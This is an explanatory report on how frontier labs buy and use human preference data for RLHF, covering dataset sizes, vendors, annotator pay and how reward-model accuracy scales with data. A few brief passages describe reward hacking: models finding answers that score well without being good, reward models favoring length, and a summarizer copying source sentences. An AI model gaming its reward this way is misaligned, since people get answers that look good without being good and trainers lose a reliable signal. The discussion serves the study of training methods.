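# What human preference data costs frontier AI labs, and how much of it they collect

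## What does a lab buy when it buys human preferences?

Human preference data is a record of people's judgments about which of several answers from an AI model is better. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable language models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta), pay people called annotators to make these judgments and train models on the results. The basic unit is the comparison, one judgment of which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Labs usually reach annotators through a vendor, a company such as Scale AI, Surge AI or Mercor that recruits them and sells their work.

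Labs need human judgments because a language model is first trained only to predict the next word across a huge body of text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that this objective differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Nobody has a formula that scores a poem or a piece of advice, but people can still tell a better answer from a worse one, and they find this much easier than writing the better one themselves. Lambert's textbook chapter *Preference Data* gives this asymmetry as a core reason training on human preferences works so well.

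### From one choice to a trained model

Meta described its procedure in *Llama 2* (2023), the paper that accompanied a family of open models. An annotator wrote a prompt and chose between two answers according to written criteria. The answers came from two variants of the model with different settings for randomness. The annotator then rated how much better the chosen answer was on a four-step scale, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better/unsure". Meta collected judgments of helpfulness and safety separately because an answer, such as instructions for making a bomb, can be both helpful and unsafe.

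Elsewhere, the prompts come from the public. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the news site 404 Media that draws on leaked documents, describes hundreds of OpenAI contractors who read real ChatGPT prompts, summarize what the user seems to want, then rate and critique a set of generated answers.

The choices become training material for a reward model, a model that learns to score answers the way the annotators would. It takes in a prompt and one answer and puts out a single number. A formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 links those numbers to the annotators' choices:

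$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and the formula converts the gap between them into the probability that an annotator picks A. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead for A gives about 73%, and a three-point lead gives about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as likely as possible. Only the gaps matter, since adding ten to every score would leave every probability unchanged. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues set it so that human-written answers score zero on average.

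The last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The language model answers a new prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and the training algorithm shifts the language model toward answers that score higher. OpenAI's team added a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because with enough training a model will find answers that score well without being good. This stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The lab therefore pays people for a limited number of choices and gets a reward model that can score answers in their place, for as many answers as the lab has the computing power to generate.

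A reward model is only as good as the human choices it is trained on, and those are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues found that the annotators who produced their training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Their reward models predicted the choices of annotators whose data they had trained on 72% of the time, and those of other annotators 70% of the time. Accuracy depends heavily on how far apart the two answers are in quality. Meta's reward model for helpfulness matched the annotators on 81% of the helpfulness pairs they had marked "significantly better", but on only 55% of the near-ties, where guessing would score 50%. Annotators may well spend longer on near-ties, even though these comparisons can be the least useful for training.

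Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many responses are not preferences at all, since people who have no opinion on a question will still answer it. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Judgments about harm are probably close to the worst case, since asking which of two summaries is clearer leaves less room for invented opinions. Still, a lab that pays for 100,000 comparisons gets fewer than 100,000 pieces of usable information, and the size of the shortfall depends on which pairs it showed to which annotators. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, therefore treats the choice of pairs and annotators as a problem of experimental design.

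### Comparisons, prompts, conversations and hours

Papers and contracts use several units for preference data, and converting between them takes care. To speed up collection, Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to rank four to nine answers to each prompt, then broke each ranking into pairs. A ranking of K answers yields K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, because each answer pairs with K − 1 others and multiplying K by K − 1 counts every pair twice.

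| Unit | What it covers | Comparisons it yields |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | One choice between two answers | 1 |
| Ranking | One annotator's ordering of K answers to a prompt | K(K − 1)/2: 6 for K = 4, 36 for K = 9 |
| Prompt | One request, with however many answers the lab sampled | 1 for a single pair, up to 36 in OpenAI's 2022 data |
| Conversation | Several exchanges with the model | 1 if the annotator judges only the last answer, otherwise one or more per turn |
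| Hour | An annotator's time | Depends on the task: 6 at ten minutes each |

OpenAI's 33,000 training prompts for the reward model could therefore represent anywhere from about 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons. Meta counted its dataset in comparisons, and had a little over 1.4 million. That is about 43 times OpenAI's number of prompts, but somewhere between 1.2 and 7 times its number of comparisons.

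Comparisons from one ranking also give less information than the same number of separate ones. If an annotator puts A above B and B above C, then A above C follows, so someone who sorts nine answers has not made 36 independent judgments. Because of this overlap, the OpenAI team's reward model overfitted when they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset. After a single pass, it had memorized its examples instead of learning the general pattern. They solved the problem by processing all pairs from a prompt together.

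When annotators compare answers within a conversation, the amount they have to read also varies. In Meta's data, the average dialogue had 3.9 turns, and the average example (the dialogue so far plus one answer) was about 800 tokens long. A token is a word or a piece of one. The average example in Anthropic's public helpfulness dataset was about 250 tokens. Both datasets count each choice as one comparison, but Meta's annotators had roughly three times as much to read.

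Many annotators sell their time by the hour. Converting an hourly rate into a price per comparison requires knowing how long a comparison takes, and task lengths vary enormously. Raters of Google's AI products had ten minutes for each task, according to a Guardian report quoted in Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*. On one Mercor project in which people wrote prompts, model answers and grading criteria, each task took several hours.

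### Why labs have to keep buying

Annotators compare answers that a particular model wrote. Once RLHF has changed the model, it writes different answers, and the reward model has to score text unlike any it was trained on. Suppose that early answers are short and annotators mostly favor the fuller of the two. Training then makes the model wordy. Annotators shown two long answers might now prefer the tighter one, but the reward model has no examples of that choice and keeps rewarding length. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, lists this shift among common sources of error in preference data and recommends collecting data repeatedly as a remedy.

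Researchers call fresh comparisons on-policy data, meaning that the model in training or a recent version of it wrote the answers being compared. In reinforcement learning, the "policy" is the model that acts. Meta collected its comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive RLHF versions of its chat model. Its researchers warned that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" without examples of the new answers, and they thought it important to gather comparisons on the latest version before each new round of tuning. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction between offline RLHF, which uses a dataset fixed in advance, and online RLHF, which collects more comparisons during training.

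It is less clear how fast the data ages. OpenAI's method worked in 2022 even though most of its comparisons came from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, and only some came from later versions. Meta kept older public datasets, built on other models' answers, in its training mixture and saw no harm from them. Lambert himself says the need for on-policy data is poorly documented, and he uses the term loosely to mean answers from the same family of models. Old comparisons probably lose value gradually, which makes preference data a recurring expense for a lab and makes data collected on another company's model an imperfect substitute for data collected on its own.

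It also makes poor timing expensive. In a typical small contract, Lambert says, the vendor delivers weekly batches over about six weeks. The buyer and vendor use the first weeks to calibrate the instructions, and the buyer can expect to discard more of the early batches than the later ones. A team whose training software or evaluations aren't ready when the data arrives pays for judgments of a model it has already replaced. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never reaches a final model. He has bought this kind of data for a team at Hugging Face, an open-source AI company, so his account reflects a buyer's experience, though not that of the largest labs.

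### Preference data is one part of human data

Comparisons are one of many kinds of human data that labs pay for. The term covers everything people produce for training and testing models. The oldest kind is the written answer, which a model learns to imitate before RLHF begins. Meta bought 27,540 written answers for Llama 2 and then stopped. Its researchers had checked 180 examples by hand and found that the model's own answers were often as good as the annotators', so they put more of the annotation effort into comparisons. Written answers do not go out of date the way comparisons do, because they do not depend on what the model currently writes.

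Rubrics are newer. A rubric is a list of criteria, often written by an expert, that a model uses to grade answers. Josh Dzieza's feature for The Verge, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) carried as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*, follows a former journalist under the pseudonym Katya who joined several hundred people on a Mercor project. They invented questions that a user might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made it ideal. Only days after the project ended, Mercor offered her a second assignment. She was to assess chatbot conversations with real users for tone and obedience to instructions, which is much closer to classic preference work.

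Other purchases involve no judgment of a model's answers. OpenAI and the vendor Handshake AI asked contractors for real documents, spreadsheets and code from their jobs, each paired with the original request, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*. Labs also buy evaluations, which test a model without training it, and RL environments, which are simulated tasks with an automatic check of success. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), Mercor's announcement of its latest funding round, discusses evaluations, post-training and practice environments but does not mention preferences. Mercor had bought Deeptune, a company that spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practice in. Because vendors sell more than comparisons, their revenue is a poor guide to what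 labs spend on comparisons alone.

### From lab to vendor to annotator

In 2022 there could be few companies between a lab and its workers. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, screened them with a test, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Google's arrangement involves more companies. The Guardian reports that thousands of raters work on Google's products through GlobalLogic, which belongs to the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi, and that Google has also used Accenture and Appen. Katya found Mercor through another firm's advertisement, which offered copywriting work from $45 an hour. An AI interviewed her, and she agreed to monitoring software on her computer. Managers referred to the lab only as "the client", and the project stopped two days after she started.

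The pay rate is what the annotator receives per hour, and the billed rate is what the lab pays the vendor for that hour. Mercor pays contractors about two-thirds of its revenue, according to a financial document obtained by The Information and summarized in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026). Its customers therefore pay, on average, roughly one and a half times what the contractors earn.

A lab that pays for human judgment cannot always be sure it is getting it. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several contractors who worked on OpenAI's models were fired for using AI to do the work.

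Labs and vendors disclose little of this. Mercor's contractors sign strict non-disclosure agreements, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026), and a contractor who knows the lab only as "the client" could not name it even without one. Vendors' standard terms often forbid the buyer to publish the data. Labs normally keep their instructions to annotators private too. Lambert notes in his course lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that OpenAI released its 2022 instructions and later deleted them.

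Most figures therefore come from four kinds of sources. Research papers such as OpenAI's and Meta's give fairly precise counts of prompts or comparisons but rarely give prices, and the most detailed ones are several years old. Leaks such as the Project Lily documents show current work, but only one project at a time. Vendors' finances show what customers pay for all kinds of human data combined. Job advertisements give the pay rates vendors offer annotators, which are lower than the rates vendors bill customers and don't show what annotators end up earning when a project stops without warning.

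A headcount is hard to interpret without knowing who is counted and over what period. Mercor says it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025 (Fortune, 2026). *The work of helping AI destroy work* (The Star, 2026), reprinted from The New York Times, reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors every day, while the company told Dzieza that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Foody's announcement puts Mercor's network at more than five million experts. Based on the weekly figure, fewer than 1% of them work in a given week.

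## How did datasets grow from thousands of comparisons to more than a million?

Researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta published the sizes of six human preference datasets between 2017 and 2023. The smallest figure is 700 comparisons, for a single simulated robot, and the largest is more than 1.4 million, for a chatbot. Much of that growth is real, but some comes from changes in what the researchers counted. Since 2023 the leading labs have published very few such figures.

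### Robots, games and short texts

The method began with video rather than language. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs by showing people pairs of one- to two-second clips and asking which showed better behavior. A robotics task used 700 of these comparisons and an Atari game used 5,500. Teaching a simulated robot to do backflips, which had no ready-made scoring formula, took 900 comparisons and less than an hour. Contractors answered in three to five seconds on average, so no task needed more than about five hours of human time.

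Those figures are per task. The researchers ran eight robotics tasks, seven games and three behaviors they invented, so if every run used its full quota, they collected about 47,000 comparisons. The number of comparisons only loosely tracks human effort. Christiano's team gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as some earlier experiments in which people judged whole runs of behavior, but used less than ten times the human time, because short clips are quicker to judge.

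Two years later, OpenAI moved to text. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2, the company's language model at the time, to continue a story in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, using 5,000 human judgments per style. Summarizing Reddit posts and news articles was harder, and the team used up to 60,000 judgments for it.

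For each of these judgments, an annotator chose the best of four texts. The annotator read the story or article only once for all four, which saved time. Each choice also gives three comparisons, since the chosen text is preferred to each of the other three, so 60,000 choices contain 180,000 pairs. The team reported the 60,000 figure. That count leaves out the test questions that Scale AI, which supplied the annotators, used to find good workers, so people did somewhat more work than it suggests.

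The 60,000 judgments were the quota for a single training run. The team also trained models on 15,000 and 30,000 judgments, with separate runs for Reddit posts and news articles. In most of these runs, annotators judged the model's latest answers while it was still training, so two runs could share the judgments collected at the start but not the later ones. OpenAI probably bought considerably more than 60,000 judgments, though it did not publish a total.

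### How fast could a vendor work in 2019?

Training a model while people are still judging its answers requires a vendor that returns labels very quickly. OpenAI's system kept at least 1,000 questions waiting with annotators at any time and retrained the reward model 19 times during a run. Scale AI's case study of this work, *How to Label 1M Data Points/Week*, reports about 5,000 labels an hour, with answers back in under 30 minutes.

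Scale's figures come from its own marketing and are slightly inconsistent. At 5,000 an hour, annotators working around the clock would produce 840,000 labels in a week, not a million. The weekly figure also probably describes Scale's capacity, not the size of a dataset OpenAI received. Still, the hourly rate is plausible. If each judgment took a minute, Scale would have needed about 83 people working at once. At that rate, the 60,000 judgments for a summarization run would have taken 12 hours.

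Large numbers of comparisons were therefore available early, but Ziegler's team found quality harder to get. Scale mixed in test questions whose answers its trusted annotators had already agreed on, and removed freelancers who did badly on them. But by the time Scale identified a poor worker, some of that person's answers could already have been used to train the reward model. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another about 61% of the time and with Scale's annotators less than half the time. Random guessing would produce 25% agreement.

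The finished model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Annotators preferred these summaries to human-written ones, perhaps because copied sentences are easy to check for accuracy. The team concluded that data quality was the limiting factor and that live collection had lowered it, so they decided to collect future data in batches.

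### Slower work on a dataset of the same size

OpenAI's next project barely increased the count. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reported 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries. Each was a choice between two summaries, so the dataset held only about a third as many pairs as one of the largest 2019 runs.

The team instead put its effort into each comparison. It recruited annotators through Upwork and two vendors, Scale AI and Lionbridge, paid them by the hour, trained them on examples the researchers had already judged, and built its own website for the work. Before reading the original post, annotators wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which brought out ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. On one subset of the data, they agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with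 one another.

The training set took "thousands of labeler hours". Even 2,000 hours would mean nearly two minutes per comparison, more than 20 times as long as Christiano's contractors spent on a pair of clips. Taking the majority verdict of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually collected only one verdict per comparison so that it could cover more comparisons.

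The dataset also grew with each batch. OpenAI sent a large set of comparisons to labelers, trained a reward model on everything collected so far, used it to produce better summaries, and sent some of those to labelers in the next batch. The label counts in the paper's appendix add up to about 10,800, 41,900, 47,100 and 64,700 comparisons at the dataset's four successive stages. Anthropic and Meta later ran the same cycle much faster and on a larger scale.

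The files OpenAI released contain far more comparisons than the published figure. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), a statistical study of preference data, uses 92,842 training comparisons from the release and 84,625 used mainly for evaluation, or about 177,000 in total, even after excluding unusable pairs. Repeat judgments may explain some of the gap, because each annotator got 10–20% of their questions from a shared pool. A published dataset size often counts only the comparisons used to train the final reward model, but the lab also pays for evaluations and repeats.

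### From one task to any request

In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a paper describing a preference dataset that covered whatever a user might ask. Stiennon's main dataset had covered only summarization. Summarization made up just 4% of the customer prompts for which Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI collected rankings, while open-ended writing made up 46% and brainstorming 11%.

A dataset this broad needs many varied prompts, and OpenAI got most of them from its customers. At first its annotators had to write the prompts, because people who used the original GPT-3 rarely typed instructions. Once an early instruction-following version was online, OpenAI could collect prompts from its users. Customers wrote 26,584 of the 33,207 prompts used to train the reward model, and annotators wrote the rest. The team removed near-duplicates and took no more than 200 prompts from any one user.

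Reading time also limited how many comparisons labs could collect. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), an OpenAI team timed its annotators and estimated that they spent 2.5 minutes reading a passage and 1.5 minutes on each comparison of two summaries. Asking for three comparisons per passage cut the average time per comparison, including reading, from 4 minutes to 2.3. Ouyang's team extended this approach by having annotators rank four to nine answers at a time.

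How much OpenAI's dataset grew between 2020 and 2022 depends heavily on the unit. The number of prompts fell by about half, from 64,832 to 33,207, but the number of pairs implied by the rankings rose to between 199,000 and 1.2 million, or 3 to 18 times the 2020 figure. Counting prompts understates how much the annotators decided, because each prompt holds several judgments, while counting all pairs overstates it, because the pairs from one ranking overlap. Eight comparisons between neighbors in the ranking are enough to put nine answers in order. Counting only neighbors gives between 100,000 and 266,000 comparisons, and the resulting increase of roughly 1.5 to 4 times the 2020 figure is probably the fairest estimate of growth.

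Anthropic built a large dataset by collecting several comparisons from each conversation. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), annotators chatted with a model about anything they liked, writing prompts as they went, and chose between two replies at every turn. They picked the better reply for the helpfulness data, while for the harmlessness data they tried to provoke the model and picked the worse reply. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons, so the dataset of roughly 162,000 comparisons represents about 40,000 conversations.

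Anthropic vetted workers by spot-checking how well they wrote, not whether they chose the right answers. It hoped that a large, varied dataset would be worth as much as a smaller one that was checked more carefully. Most of the data came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, whose workers were much faster than those on Upwork. When Anthropic first reviewed the workers, about 20 of them had produced around 80% of the data. Agreement between the workers and Anthropic's researchers was poor, at about 63%.

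Anthropic also began updating the model every week, though on a small scale. An initial model produced the answers for 86,000 of the comparisons. For another 54,000, the team typically generated 16 answers and used an early reward model to pick the best ones to show. Only 22,000 came from the last phase, when the team gave annotators new RLHF models roughly once a week for about five weeks, an average of around 4,400 comparisons a week.

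Anthropic's count of 162,000 comparisons leaves out all those in which the annotator expressed only the weakest available preference, so people made more judgments than that. Most of the data is now public, and researchers still use it four years later. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) uses a version with 160,800 training pairs.

### Meta's fourteen weeks

Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons for *Llama 2* in 14 weekly batches. The average of about 101,000 a week was more than Stiennon's whole training set and 23 times the weekly rate in Anthropic's final phase. The batches grew as Meta added annotators and the existing ones got faster with practice.

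The comparisons also became harder. Meta deliberately collected more long conversations in later batches, so annotators had more to read. As the model improved, they more often had to choose between two good answers. The share of pairs they marked as nearly equal rose sharply, and the share with a clear winner fell. Anthropic's rule would have excluded at least some of these near-ties, so the two labs' totals are not exactly comparable.

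At two minutes per comparison, Meta's dataset would have taken roughly 47,000 hours of work, or about 85 people working full time for 14 weeks. At ten minutes, the time Google allowed raters for a task, it would have taken about 420 people over the same period. A vendor that already has thousands of freelancers could manage either number, but few research teams could recruit and train that many people themselves in time for a weekly schedule.

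Volunteers produce comparisons much more slowly than Meta's annotators, who averaged more than 14,000 a day. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a public website where visitors chat with two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people between April 2023 and January 2024, and received 1,000 to 2,000 votes a day in the later months. The votes were spread across more than 50 models, with about 8,000 for each, whereas Meta could concentrate on its own models.

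The vendors were growing quickly by then. *Alignment-as-a-service*, an article in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, quotes a Forbes report that Scale AI's annualized revenue tripled between early 2022 and late 2023 because of demand for RLHF. It also quotes the Anthropic researcher Ethan Perez, who said that collecting human data through Surge AI had come to resemble "launching a job on a cluster". That quotation comes from Surge's promotional material, so it probably describes the process at its best. The remaining requirement was money. Lambert calls Llama 2 the most public example of what labs were buying, at an estimated $6–10 million for the comparisons.

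Meta trained its reward models on about 2.9 million comparisons, a total sometimes given as the size of its dataset. About half of them came from existing open datasets, so the 1.4 million figure better measures how much human judgment Meta bought.

| Year | Unit counted | Published number | Pairs this implies | Annotators | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Choice between two video clips | 700 per robotics task, 5,500 per Atari game | The same | Contractors, plus the researchers for some tasks | Christiano and colleagues |
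| 2019 | Choice of the best of four texts | 5,000 per style, up to 60,000 per summarization run | 15,000 and 180,000 | Freelancers through Scale AI | Ziegler and colleagues |
| 2020 | Choice between two summaries | 64,832 | 64,832 | Workers from Upwork, Scale AI and Lionbridge | Stiennon and colleagues |
| 2022 | Prompt with four to nine ranked answers | 33,207 | 199,000 to 1.2 million | About 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI | Ouyang and colleagues |
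| 2022 | Choice between two replies, without the weakest preferences | About 162,000 | About 162,000 | Workers from Mechanical Turk and Upwork | Bai and colleagues |
| 2023 | Choice between two replies | 1,418,091 | 1,418,091 | A pool that grew over 14 weeks | *Llama 2* |

The growth rate depends heavily on the starting point. Llama 2's dataset is about 2,000 times the size of the one for a 2017 robotics task, but only about 30 times the size of everything Christiano's team collected if each run used its full quota. It is 24 times the size of a 2019 summarization run with 60,000 judgments, or 8 times if measured in pairs. Human effort has grown faster than dataset size since 2017, because a person can judge two short clips in seconds but needs longer to read a conversation.

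### What labs have disclosed since

Meta's next major report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), breaks down its human preference data by category but omits the total number of comparisons. General English made up 82% of the comparisons, coding 7%, reasoning and tool use 6%, and other languages 5%.

The table shows that the average example annotators had to read was about 1,040 tokens long, roughly 30% longer than in Llama 2. Coding examples averaged about 1,620 tokens, so coding made up 11% of the text but only 7% of the comparisons. If Meta had collected another 1.4 million comparisons with the same mix, about 98,000 would have been about code, though the true number could be well above or below that.

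OpenAI, Anthropic and Google appear to have published no comparison counts for the models they have released since 2023. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process. He writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. Nobody outside the labs knows how much of the preference data for the latest models comes from people and how much from other models. That leaves Llama 2's 1.4 million as the largest published count, and outsiders have no good way to tell whether labs now buy more comparisons than that or fewer.

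Labs may no longer buy all their comparisons. In his textbook, Lambert shows a ChatGPT screen where the user picks the better of two answers, and he says such screens are common across the industry. Some companies train on these choices, while others only use them to evaluate models. If 10 million users each made one such choice a year, a company would collect seven times as many comparisons in that year as Meta bought for Llama 2, without paying any annotators. Users get no instructions and have no particular reason to read carefully, so their choices are probably noisier than those of paid annotators.

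Researchers outside the labs still work at roughly the scale of 2020 to 2022. *RightDiff* (2026), a paper on reward models, pools four public sources into about 109,000 pairs, less than a tenth of what Meta collected three years earlier. One source creates its pairs by planting bugs in computer programs, so the better answer is known without human judgment. The researchers used about 55,000 of the pairs, fewer than Stiennon's team used in 2020 to teach a model to summarize Reddit posts. They chose 5,000 of these because an earlier version of their model answered them correctly only some of the time.

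## How much does more preference data improve a model?

More comparisons make a reward model more accurate, but the returns fall quickly. In a 2020 test at OpenAI, each further point of accuracy took almost twice as many comparisons as the point before. Whether more data is worth paying for depends partly on which judgments the lab needs, because extra comparisons help with some far more than others. It also depends on whether the chatbot improves, since a more accurate reward model often doesn't lead to a better one.

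### The gain from doubling a dataset

Stiennon and colleagues tested this by training seven reward models, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), on between 8,000 and 64,000 of their comparisons of Reddit summaries. Doubling the data raised accuracy on unseen comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the size of the reward model raised it by about 1.8. Over the full range tested, eight times as much data added about 3 points, and a model 80 times as large added about 11. A lab can therefore raise accuracy by using more computing power as well as by collecting more comparisons.

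Bai and colleagues saw a similar pattern at Anthropic, where accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time the dataset or the model grew by a given factor. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), however, reward models of every size did little better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger reward model, rather than people, labeled those comparisons. Human labels are noisier, so the threshold with human data is probably higher.

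*Llama 2* reports that the accuracy of Meta's reward models had "not yet plateaued" as weekly batches of preference data arrived. Meta took this as a sign that more annotation would help further. However, accuracy can keep rising even when each additional batch adds very little. Meta's final reward model for helpfulness picked the annotators' preferred answer 63.2% of the time on Meta's own test. GPT-4, which had no training on Meta's data, did so 58.6% of the time when asked which answer was better.

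More data may also reduce the need for a large reward model. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) reports steady gains from both more data and larger models on PRISM, a dataset of human preferences, but the gap between large and small models narrowed as the data grew.

### What three more points would take

Suppose a lab starts with Stiennon's 64,832 comparisons and gains 1.1 points per doubling. To gain g points, it needs a total of

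$$N = 64{,}832 \times 2^{\,g/1.1}$$

A three-point gain takes about 2.7 doublings of the dataset (3 ÷ 1.1), which makes it 6.6 times as large. The lab has to buy about 364,000 more comparisons.

| Gain in accuracy | Total comparisons needed | Bought for this point |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 65,000 | – |
| 1 point | 122,000 | 57,000 |
| 2 points | 229,000 | 107,000 |
| 3 points | 429,000 | 201,000 |

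Each additional point costs nearly twice as much as the last because doubling the data means buying as many comparisons as the lab already owns. A doubling adds 1.1 points, so gaining one point takes slightly less than a doubling and requires 1.88 times as many new comparisons as the previous point.

A lab that already has a large dataset must pay much more for the same improvement. Three more points would take another 8 million comparisons on top of Meta's 1.4 million, or about a year and a half of collection at Meta's average weekly pace. This estimate assumes that a rate measured on short summaries, with at most 64,000 comparisons, still holds for long conversations and a dataset 22 times the size, and nobody has published a test of that assumption.

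### Fifteen million pairs from public forums

One way to avoid paying for preference data is to use preferences that people have already expressed for other reasons. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen group and Fudan University, paired replies to the same internet forum post and counted the one with more net upvotes as preferred. They first trained reward models on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites. StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, gave better results than Reddit or Quora on every benchmark. Its mathematics board alone did about as well as the whole network, even on general preferences.

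They then gathered about 15 million StackExchange pairs, over ten times as many comparisons as Meta bought, and trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on them. The benefit depended on the ability they tested:

- **Spotting bad answers that look good.** These tests used answers with planted factual errors, or well-written answers that missed the question. Models of every size kept improving as the data grew.
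- **Recognizing correct answers in math, code and general knowledge.** The smallest model didn't improve on any of these tests. The 7-billion-parameter model improved a little on two and got worse on some of the harder ones. Only the largest improved on all of them.
- **Predicting which answer people or GPT-4 would like better.** No model kept improving with more data. Performance soon leveled off, and on some tests it declined.

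Wang's team traced part of the failure on subjective tests to style. Early in training, the model judged 82% of pairs correctly when the longer reply had won, but only 57% when the shorter one had. More data slowly corrected this bias toward length. But some tests, including those based on Chatbot Arena votes, also favor longer replies, so a less biased model can score worse on them. When the researchers adjusted for style, the largest model beat the 7-billion-parameter one on most of the subjective tests. More data still brought no clear gain, and the researchers left the reason as an open question.

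Software can check much of the work in math and code, so labs need people most for subjective judgments, where the 15 million pairs helped least. Wang and colleagues concluded that better annotation methods would matter more for these judgments than more data. But forum votes also reflect what suits a forum, so the result doesn't rule out gains from millions of comparisons made by trained annotators.

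Training on the forum data before a conventional preference dataset made the largest model better at predicting Chatbot Arena votes. Its accuracy rose from 64.8% to 66.7% when the conventional dataset had 7,000 pairs, but only from 68.1% to 68.9% when it had 800,000. Free data can therefore partly substitute for paid comparisons, and is most useful to teams that have few of them.

### Careful labels or more labels?

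Nvidia's *HelpSteer2* dataset (2024) contains only about ten thousand pairs of answers, a tenth as many as the datasets then in common use. Even so, a reward model trained on it scored 92.0% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the best result as of June 2024. The score also reflects the powerful internal model that Nvidia started from. The choice of starting model can matter more than a large difference in model size. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found that reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model judged math better than others built on a Llama model ten times as large.

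The WorldPM experiments allow a fairer comparison because Wang's team trained the same 72-billion-parameter model on three datasets of very different sizes. HelpSteer2 is the smallest, and the other two are UltraFeedback and RLHFlow. The figures below are for training without the forum data and are adjusted for style.

| Training data | Pairs | Predicting Chatbot Arena votes | Recognizing correct math | Recognizing the less harmful answer |
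|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | About 7,000 | 64.8% | 69.9% | 69.4% |
| UltraFeedback | About 100,000 | 65.1% | 72.8% | 69.6% |
| RLHFlow | About 800,000 | 68.1% | 79.4% | 60.5% |

The small, carefully labeled dataset nearly matched one 14 times its size on two of the three tests. It did worse than one more than 100 times its size on votes and math, but much better on harmlessness. The datasets also differ in their prompts and labeling methods, so size explains only part of the gaps.

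Adding more examples from the same dataset doesn't always help either. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) compared four datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 examples and found that the benefit of adding examples varied among them. On RewardBench, which covers tasks outside the training data, adding examples sometimes lowered the score. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that training on a curated mixture worked better than training on nearly all the popular open datasets combined.

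A large dataset can also contain useful information that ordinary training fails to extract. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, trained a small reward model on 155,577 Arena votes and tested it on science, math and coding. They measured its loss, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to the answers people preferred. A model that gives each answer in a pair a 50% chance has a loss of 0.693, and theirs did only slightly better, at 0.663. They then used 6,796 carefully labeled pairs to learn how heavily to weight each vote in training, and the loss fell to 0.557. This made the improvement over guessing more than four times as large, with no additional votes. In another experiment, adding 110,000 AI-labeled pairs to 45,000 human ones helped only after the team weighted the examples in the same way.

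Extra information about each pair can also reduce the number of pairs a lab needs. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses agreement among annotators to estimate how strongly people prefer one answer. This method matched ordinary training on RewardBench with about 30% fewer pairs, but the dataset had four annotations for each pair. A lab that normally pays for one annotation per pair would spend less on pairs but more on annotations. The paper also tested response time, which costs nothing extra to record, but it worked poorly.

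Written criteria can help a model learn from even less data. In *CDRRM* (2026), a judge model that received a rubric with each example improved markedly between 1,000 and 3,000 training examples, then leveled off, even when given 20,000. *CDRRM* attributes this to the rubric supplying much of what the judge would otherwise have to learn.

The case for careful labeling is strong for a team with a small budget. But no published experiment has tested a few thousand good comparisons against a million equally good ones, so the evidence doesn't show that the smaller set can replace the larger one.

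### Disagreement limits measurable accuracy

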